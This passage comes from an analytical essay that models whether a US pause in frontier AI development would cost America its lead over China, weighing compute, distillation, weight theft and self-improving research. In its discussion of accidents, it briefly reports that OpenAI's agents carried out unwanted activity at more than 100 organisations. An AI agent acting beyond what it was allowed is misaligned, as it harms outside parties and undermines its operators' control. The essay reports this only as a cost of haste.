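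A US pause might make such a project more likely, because Chinese leaders would see a chance to win, but it might also make the project seem less urgent. Epoch AI saw signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government wants to push harder for AGI, but neither the plan nor any other source establishes how Beijing would respond to a pause.

Chinese companies could also try to hire US researchers who had less to do, but pay is an obstacle. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. The US companies could keep paying them from sales of existing models. Most Chinese AI researchers who have gone to US institutions have also stayed there.

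More staff would also help less than more chips. The AI Futures Project calculated that a thousand times as many top researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would have to share the same compute for their experiments. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, 10 percent more of them would add less than 5 percent to v. Doubling the number would make progress about 1.4 times as fast and shorten the overtaking time from ten months to seven and a half. The group says a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers", which seems too strong given its own figures. But a pause is unlikely to double the staff of China's laboratories, and recruits' knowledge of unpublished US methods may help more than their work.

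| Change to one input | Overtaking time in a full pause (months) |
|---|---|
| None (12 points, 14 points a year) | 10 |
| Lead 2.5 points smaller or larger | 8 to 12 |
| Distillation ends at once | 14 to 20 |
| Chinese compute grows at half its present rate | 14 to 21 |
| Chinese developers lose half their compute | 14 |
| Chinese developers double their research staff | 7.5 |
| China receives 3 million H200s | 7.5 |
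| China triples the compute of its leading developer | about 4 |

Several of these changes could happen together and partly cancel out. For example, losing a threefold saving from distillation and tripling the leading developer's compute would leave the result at ten months.

### Theft of models and research secrets

All these calculations assume that the lead shrinks gradually. A thief who copied the weights (trained parameters) of the best US model would erase all 12 points of it at once. The Chinese state could run the model as soon as it had enough suitable chips, and Chinese developers could use the weights to train other models far more thoroughly than they can with only the answers the model gives customers.

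Stolen research secrets would take longer to have an effect. A Chinese laboratory would still have to train its own model, but it could skip most of the experiments that failed in the United States. If the secrets doubled what it could do with its compute, they would be worth four months, or nearly five of the 12 points.

Theft is a danger with or without a pause. In the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading US model at a stage when there is no pause, and China's lag shrinks from about six months to two. A lag remains because US developers keep advancing and China has too little compute to keep up. If the theft happened during a pause, China would stay level with US developers until they started again, or would move ahead of them.

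On the other hand, a pause limits how advanced a stolen model can be. Suppose a theft takes place six months from now and both countries would otherwise gain 14 points a year. China would obtain a model at 181 without a pause and at 174 with one. The US lead disappears in both cases, but with a pause the stolen model is half a year less advanced. At the middle speed, a theft after a full year of pause would gain China nothing, because its own models would already be stronger.

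The AI Futures Project suggests that pacing could even enlarge the US lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. US companies are far from secure against a determined state, so if they reached those levels quickly, China might steal the models right afterwards. If they used the extra time to protect their weights, they might hold a lead later, when it would be more valuable. This works only if security improves faster during a pause than it would have otherwise. Nobody has published a probability of theft that could be used to compare that risk with the risk of being overtaken, so the overtaking times here leave theft out.

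### Starting again

When a pause ends, US developers do not have a stronger model the next day. A new training run might take three months, and Chinese developers would keep gaining on them until it finished. The lead survives if:

length of pause + time to a new model < D / v

If the pause starts on 5 December and a new model takes three months, the United States could pause for at most about six months and stay ahead of a China advancing at the middle speed. The limit is a little over twelve months if China is slow and only two if it is fast. Developers who had saved a half-finished training run when the pause began could resume it and gain some weeks.

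Paused companies would restart with most of what they had before. The AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause would make companies use all their compute to serve customers, which would bring in money for staff and chips. The group lists two loopholes in this policy. Companies could generate training data and store it for later, and their researchers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Both would shorten the restart, as would any research ideas that staff had worked out on paper but could not yet test.

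Unless the pause also covered chip purchases, US companies would have more chips at the end of it than at the start. At its recent rate, US compute would grow 1.9-fold in six months, so companies could restart research mostly on new chips, without taking old ones away from customers. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, growth in compute accounts for a little over half of US progress, and that growth would have continued during the pause. US developers might therefore recover up to four of the seven points missed in six months with their first full training run. If the pause had also halted chip purchases, companies would have no reserve of new chips and would have to cut their service to customers or restart research at a lower speed.

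The only direct evidence comes from the stops of summer 2026. OpenAI stopped only parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). US developers still gained 12 points between April and November, so a partial stop of a few weeks seems to do little lasting harm. A complete stop of six months might do more harm, because staff could leave for other work and customers could sign long contracts for the idle chips.

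The AI Futures Project assumes that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The government would have to decide early, because US developers would need three months to produce a new model. In that time, Chinese developers at the middle speed would gain three and a half points, and their released models are probably a few weeks older than their best ones. US developers would therefore have to start again when the best released Chinese model scored about 170. That leaves little margin for surprise, since Moonshot's last release raised the Chinese record by almost five points in one day.

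### One month is safe, and any pause loses the race

Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, claimed in November that the US could slow down for about a month without risking its lead, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin a slowdown without an international agreement. The post originally contrasted China's actual lag with an AI 2027 forecast that China would be only one to three months behind. A reader pointed out that AI 2027 had China that close only after a model was stolen. Abu Baker accepted the correction but kept the conclusion.

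The calculation supports that conclusion. A one-month full stop loses between 0.7 and 1.8 points out of 12. Even if US developers then needed three months to produce a new model, they would have it about a month before a fast follower caught up. The conclusion would fail if the pause lasted several months or if someone stole the weights.

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten defended the opposite view. One argued that even a pause that China agreed to would let China catch up, unless the pause also stopped the production of chips and chip factories. Another feared that China would cheat after some years and that the United States would discover its ten-year lead had shrunk to two years or nothing. A third replied that the United States could stay ahead in chips if it did not pause chip production. At recent growth rates, the third reader is right about compute, because the US advantage would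 keep growing as long as US purchases continued.

A pause of one or two months would not lose the United States its lead in models, and a pause of up to six months probably would not. A one-year pause is much more likely to. If it began on 5 December and a new US model took another three months, the United States would keep its lead only if Chinese developers gained less than about 9 points a year. That is close to the slow trend, and their progress might fall to that trend if they lost all access to US models. For a two-year pause, they would have to gain less than about 5 points a year, which is slower than the frontier moved before reasoning models existed.

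## Whether a lost lead could be recovered

If US developers stopped for two years and Chinese developers kept up the frontier's usual pace, China would finish about 16 ECI points ahead. Opponents of a pause can argue that the United States would never catch up, because AI systems increasingly build their own successors and the country with the better systems would build new ones faster. Supporters of pacing reply that AI research also needs chips, and the United States has far more of them.

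### Why a lead might be permanent

The argument that the loss would be permanent starts from how much AI research AI already does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people wrote the company's code until 2023, chatbots then supplied short snippets, and since 2025 agents have been able to write and edit entire files. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading US laboratory would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. A laboratory with better models would then also have better researchers.

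In its paper on 2028, Anthropic describes the same loop starting with compute. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to train efficiently. As models take over the research, the loop strengthens, and the advantage in compute grows into "a durable lead in AI itself". The company also warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

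Anthropic's version of the argument is too weak to support the objection to a pause. Anthropic claims that the country with more chips will pull ahead, but the United States would still have more chips after a halt to training. A lost lead would be permanent only if having the better model mattered more than having more compute.

### A fixed lag on an accelerating curve

An accelerating curve shows what self-improvement adds. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year now, its pace doubles every year, and the follower repeats everything the leader did six months later. After t years the lead in points is:

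lead = (14 / ln 2) × 2^t × (1 − 2^(−0.5)) ≈ 5.9 × 2^t

| Years from now | Leader's pace (points a year) | Lead if the pace doubles yearly (points) | Lead if the pace stays at 14 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 5.9 | 7 |
| 1 | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 56 | 24 | 7 |
| 3 | 112 | 47 | 7 |

The follower stays six months behind, but the difference in capability grows eightfold in three years. That difference would matter to a general or a hacker, because six months could eventually separate a model that finds a few flaws in a network from one that takes over the network.

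However, if each country's speed of progress depends only on how good its own models are, the follower reaches every level the same number of months after the leader. To lengthen its lead in months as well, the leader needs something else, such as more compute or methods that the follower can't copy.

On this curve, a country that is six months ahead and stops for nine months restarts three months behind and stays there. If the new leader is gaining 14 points a year at the restart, the gap grows from about 3 points then to 26 points three years later. An accelerating follower would also catch up sooner. If Chinese developers started at 14 points a year and doubled their pace annually, they would close the present 12-point gap in eight months, instead of ten at a constant pace.

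China would have to want this kind of acceleration. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten wrote that the Chinese did not really believe in self-improving AI and were content to stay one or two years behind while they put weaker models to work in factories, robots and drones. That description is becoming outdated. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, which makes the Z.ai models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", the runaway progress that might follow once AI does all AI research, but it did not call for slowing down.

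### How good the evidence of acceleration is

The most striking evidence is the pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, so a lower loss is better.

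*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to these figures. Before February 2026 the loss fell by 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, so nine months now bring about as much improvement as five years did before. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a new model gives to the right answer now rises by 17 percent a year, up from 2 percent.

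The steep line depends on only 13 models over about four years, all from one company. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks they may show OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but thinks METR should have tested it first. If it is right, the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas.

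Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference equals a year and a half of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

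Loss can also fall faster without a matching acceleration in capability indices. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, do not break their trends as OpenAI's loss does. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. US developers gained about 22 ECI points a year between April and November 2026, but a fast stretch of 200 days can occur without a lasting change of pace. The 12-point lead over China is measured on the ECI, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that the lead is growing seven times as fast.

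Earlier changes in the pace of AI progress don't establish a feedback loop either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures, based on the coding test WeirdML, showed none. That test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models for those conditions.

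In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist broke down the ECI record by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's pace was fairly steady before and after its speedup. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic took up later. Many people have instead attributed Anthropic's speedup to its coding agents.

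This history is evidence against the claim that lost leads are permanent. OpenAI dominated the frontier after its jump, but Anthropic still caught up and took the record. Both companies are American and could buy the same chips, so this is weak evidence about a rival under export controls. But it shows that a developer with enough compute can recover from being behind, even while the leader is using AI in its own research.

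Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the loop more seriously. He splits it into three steps: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. After reading METR's November assessment of Anthropic, he concluded that AI labour had already made research about twice as fast without running short of compute for experiments. This counts against the prediction by some economists that such a shortage would appear at once. Davidson still thinks one could appear later, and he considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

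### What the compute advantage could win back

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down and still keep its lead because its lasting advantage is compute. The short version of the argument, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), credits Lennart Heim of RAND and the think tank IFP with earlier forms of it.

If speed rises as a fixed power of compute, Parrack's estimate that a leading US laboratory's 3.5-fold edge over a Chinese rival makes its research 1.9 times as fast implies an exponent of:

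ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 = 0.51

With this exponent, doubling a laboratory's compute makes its research about 1.4 times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that having a thousand times as many researchers with the same compute would make research 25 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.47 for researchers. If doubling both researchers and compute doubles the speed, the two exponents add up to 1, so the exponent for compute is 0.53, which is similar to the value used here.

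To match the Chinese laboratory's pace, the US laboratory needs only the same amount of research compute. If the Chinese laboratory puts all its compute into research, that amount is 1/3.5, or 29 percent, of the US laboratory's total. If the Chinese laboratory uses half its compute to serve customers, the share falls to 14 percent. The exponent doesn't affect these shares, but it determines how quickly the US laboratory could gain ground by putting all its compute into research.

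| US laboratory's compute edge | Share needed to match a rival that puts everything into research | Research speed with all compute, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 | 29% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 11% | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

If research speed scales with compute raised to an exponent of 0.5, a US laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute would need 64 percent of its own compute to do research 1.5 times as fast as the rival. It would need 51 percent at an exponent of 0.7, and at 0.3 it could not reach that speed even with all of its compute.

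Parrack suggests that US laboratories could spend twice as much compute on research as their Chinese rivals and use the rest for safety and security. At the implied exponent, they would do research 1.4 times as fast as those rivals while using 57 percent of their own compute for it. The AI Futures Project's pacing proposal is much stricter, leaving at most 5 percent of a company's compute for making models more capable. Under that limit, a US laboratory would do research at roughly 40 percent of its rival's speed if the rival put all of its compute into research, and roughly 60 percent if the rival put in half.

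The exponent is likely to rise as AI does more of the research. Human researchers can't be copied, so today companies mostly use extra chips to run more experiments. AI researchers run on chips, so a company with more compute could add both researchers and experiments. Automation therefore gives an advantage both to the country with better models and to the country with more chips.

Some methods also work better in larger training runs, which would help whoever has more compute. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*: a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. If the benefit grows evenly between those sizes, a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its rival would get only about 15 percent more from the method. Such methods would add little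 to the US advantage unless their benefits grew much faster with scale than in this example.

Parrack also thinks that pacing might not slow companies down, because companies in a hurry lose time to accidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, and it has had to pause work and cancel a release. A company that loses two months a year to such setbacks would make the same progress by working all year at 83 percent speed without them. This is plausible for mild pacing, but a complete stop of six months would lose far more time than it could save by preventing accidents.

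US and Chinese developers have both improved by roughly 14 ECI points a year, although Parrack's estimate implies that US laboratories do research almost twice as fast. The most likely reason is that Chinese developers copy methods and distil US models. If China led, US developers could copy in turn, especially from open-weight models. But they could not count on this, because Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their best models closed.

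### How far behind is too far

Parrack's figure of 1.9 applies "at equal capability". If China had overtaken the United States, its better models would speed up its research, and the US advantage in compute would have to outweigh that. Suppose research speed doubles with every h points of capability. A US laboratory that is B points behind still does research faster as long as:

1.9 > 2^(B/h), or B < 0.93h

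Below that limit, the US laboratory catches up. Above it, the Chinese laboratory extends its lead even with less compute, and the lead is permanent unless the United States can copy Chinese methods or add chips.

Nobody has measured h, the number of points of progress it takes for research speed to double. If AI assistance caused the whole rise in the US pace from 14 to 22 points a year, and the rise happened over about 14 points of progress, h is roughly 21. If some of the rise had other causes, h is higher and a lost lead is easier to recover.

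The next table assumes that Chinese developers started at 162 in October, gained 14 points a year at first, and gained faster as their models improved. It also assumes that US developers would take three months to train a new model after the pause.

| Points that double research speed (h) | Largest deficit the US could make up (points) | China draws level (months from 23 October 2026) | Longest recoverable pause from 5 December (months) |
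|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 20 | 19 | 8 | 12 |
| 40 | 37 | 9 | 24 |
| No feedback | no limit | 10 | no limit |

In the first row, which is close to the fear behind the objection, a pause of more than five months would be a mistake the United States could not correct. But Chinese capability in that row would become infinite within about a year, which is impossible, so the feedback would have to weaken before then. The same problem arises after about two years in the second row and four in the third, so the model is useful only for comparing the early months.

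Without feedback, the United States would recover from any deficit as long as it did research faster than China. If it were 16 points behind and China gained 14 points a year, it would catch up in 15 months by advancing 1.9 times as fast as China. At its recent pace of 22 points a year, it would need two years, so it may spend a long period in second place even if it can recover the lead.

### Pooled chips, failed controls and accidents

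Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail. China might pool its chips while US companies kept theirs separate, export controls might collapse while the United States was slowing down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling China's chips would hurt the United States most if it happened quickly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the largest US project has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of a single Chinese project. With Parrack's exponent, the US project would do research 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one, and would need 50 to 67 percent of its compute just to match China's pace. The United States could still recover from a small deficit, but doing so would leave little compute for anything else. The US government could respond by pooling American chips too, although companies competing with each other to raise money would resist.

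A collapse of export controls would be worse. Astral Codex Ten cites IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and with large-scale legal sales, about twice as much. The leading Chinese laboratory's share of Chinese compute seems to be about 2.6 times as large as its US counterpart's share of American compute. If that remained true and the national ratio fell to two, the Chinese laboratory would have more compute than the American one, eliminating the advantage that was supposed to win back the lead.

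Beijing's reluctance to import legally sold chips has helped keep them out so far, but Washington can't rely on that. A government planning a long pause would need to settle its export policy first.

The US could plausibly lose its lead by accident, because the lead is uncertain by several months and a single Chinese release can shrink it sharply. A deficit of five points would still be recoverable if research speed doubled every 20 points. China's better models would make its research 1.2 times as fast at equal compute, but the US laboratory would still be working about 1.6 times as fast as its rival overall. US companies could also quickly move chips from serving customers to research, which a country without spare chips cannot do. Outside tests of Chinese models every few months would make a small deficit less likely to grow large unnoticed.

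### What safety rules cost by comparison

Most safety rules would reduce the US lead so little that recovery would hardly be an issue. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies and to test whether their models could help attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. He put the testing at perhaps $25 million, against $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6. Employees of AI companies told him that delay and staff time would raise the total to about 1 percent of the training cost. Outside audits and checks on where chips are might add another 1 percent.

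A tenfold US advantage in compute would then fall to about 9.8-fold. With US compute growing 3.5-fold a year, the loss is worth six days:

ln (10 / 9.8) / ln 3.5 = 0.016 years

Alexander considers that he may be wrong by a factor of ten and that there may be ten such rules. If each one raised the cost of training by 10 percent, together they would multiply it by 2.6, which is worth about nine months. He grants that costs of this size could decide a close race. He also fears that unrestricted sales would reduce a 30-fold advantage in new chips to 1.7-fold, a loss worth more than two years by the same conversion.

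The accounting doesn't cover a pause by the United States alone. Alexander points out that Pause AI, the best-known organisation campaigning for a pause, wants a treaty that binds China too. He also thinks some safety rules could lengthen the US lead, because they would make companies protect their models from spies and would help officials find smuggled chips.

### The leads that forecasters expected

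AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had China three to six months behind through 2028, despite stealing secrets and models. It underestimated China's lag for 2026. In early December of that year, released Chinese models were about six to seven and a half months behind US ones, and Chinese developers needed about nine more months to reach the US level at that time.

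Two of the group's assumptions help explain the difference. It expected the US and Chinese shares of world compute to stay near 75 and 15 percent, but by Epoch AI's latest estimate China has only about 10 percent. It also assumed China would start pooling its chips in 2026, but the leading Chinese developers are still separate companies. The group chose its assumptions to favour China and wrote that relaxing any of them would widen the US lead.

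Its case for a US win depends on the decisive period of self-improvement coming in 2027 and 2028, as it expected, before China could make enough chips of its own. If enforcement of the controls stayed mediocre, China might make significant numbers of chips in the early 2030s, and a slight US lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Robust enforcement could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s and preserve a strong US lead to 2035 or beyond. The group accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s.

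Anthropic's projected lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 is more ambitious. The company cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. At the recent growth rate of US compute, an 11-fold advantage equals a lead of 23 months, near the top of the company's range.

But that conversion assumes that Chinese developers get each efficiency gain as late as they get the chips. If they got the gains immediately, and efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year, the same compute advantage would give a lead of only about 13 months in models. A smaller compute advantage between individual laboratories would shorten the lead further. The upper half of Anthropic's range therefore depends on companies keeping their research methods secret, which they have so far found difficult.

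According to Anthropic, such a lead would let democracies set the rules for AI and negotiate with China from strength. It would also reduce the pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly. The lead would permit a year or two of delay under Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by the size of their lead, though Anthropic did not present the lead as time for a pause.

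As an example of a lead's value, Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used early access to Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built that model first, Anthropic argues, Beijing could have used the flaws to break into American infrastructure. Recovering the lead later would not undo such a break-in, so even a temporary loss at the wrong moment might do lasting harm.

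### The conditions that decide it

The United States' recovery from a pause could depend on whether it keeps building data centres during the pause. The table shows a leading US laboratory after a one-year pause, using Parrack's exponent and assuming that research speed doubles every 20 points.

| During the pause | Compute edge afterwards | Research speed at equal capability | Largest deficit it could make up (points) |
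|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries add compute at recent rates | 4.5 | 2.2 | 22 |
| US purchases stop, and China adds only its own chips | 2.5 | 1.6 | 14 |
| US purchases stop, and Chinese compute grows at its recent rate | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4 |

With the same feedback, China would be about 19 points ahead by the time US developers had trained a new model. They could make that up if they had kept buying chips, but not if they had stopped. Without feedback, the deficit would be only about seven points. US developers could recover it in the first two cases but would need many years in the last.

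Whether a lost lead could be recovered also depends on the kind of limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that companies would use the wait to find better training methods, or get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Both would weaken the limit as a safety measure but help recover the lead, because a company that had collected a year's worth of better methods could apply them all in its first new training run.

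A pause in 2027 would be easier to recover from than one in 2030, as long as export controls hold, because China can't yet make enough chips to replace the ones it buys, rents or smuggles. Each month of an early pause would also give up fewer points, 1.2 at a pace of 14 points a year, compared with 2.3 if AI assistance has doubled the pace by 2030. But Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposal, that researchers could learn little from weak models, applies to any early pause.

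How far research depends on compute is the hardest condition to judge. The evidence so far favours recovery from a short pause, since laboratories have repeatedly caught up with each other and the ECI has not shown the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss. The evidence is much weaker for a pause of a year or more, because AI has never before done most of the research. The companies already have data that would help. Davidson has asked them to publish measurements of how much their training methods improve at different scales, which would show how far a laboratory with better models but fewer chips could get.
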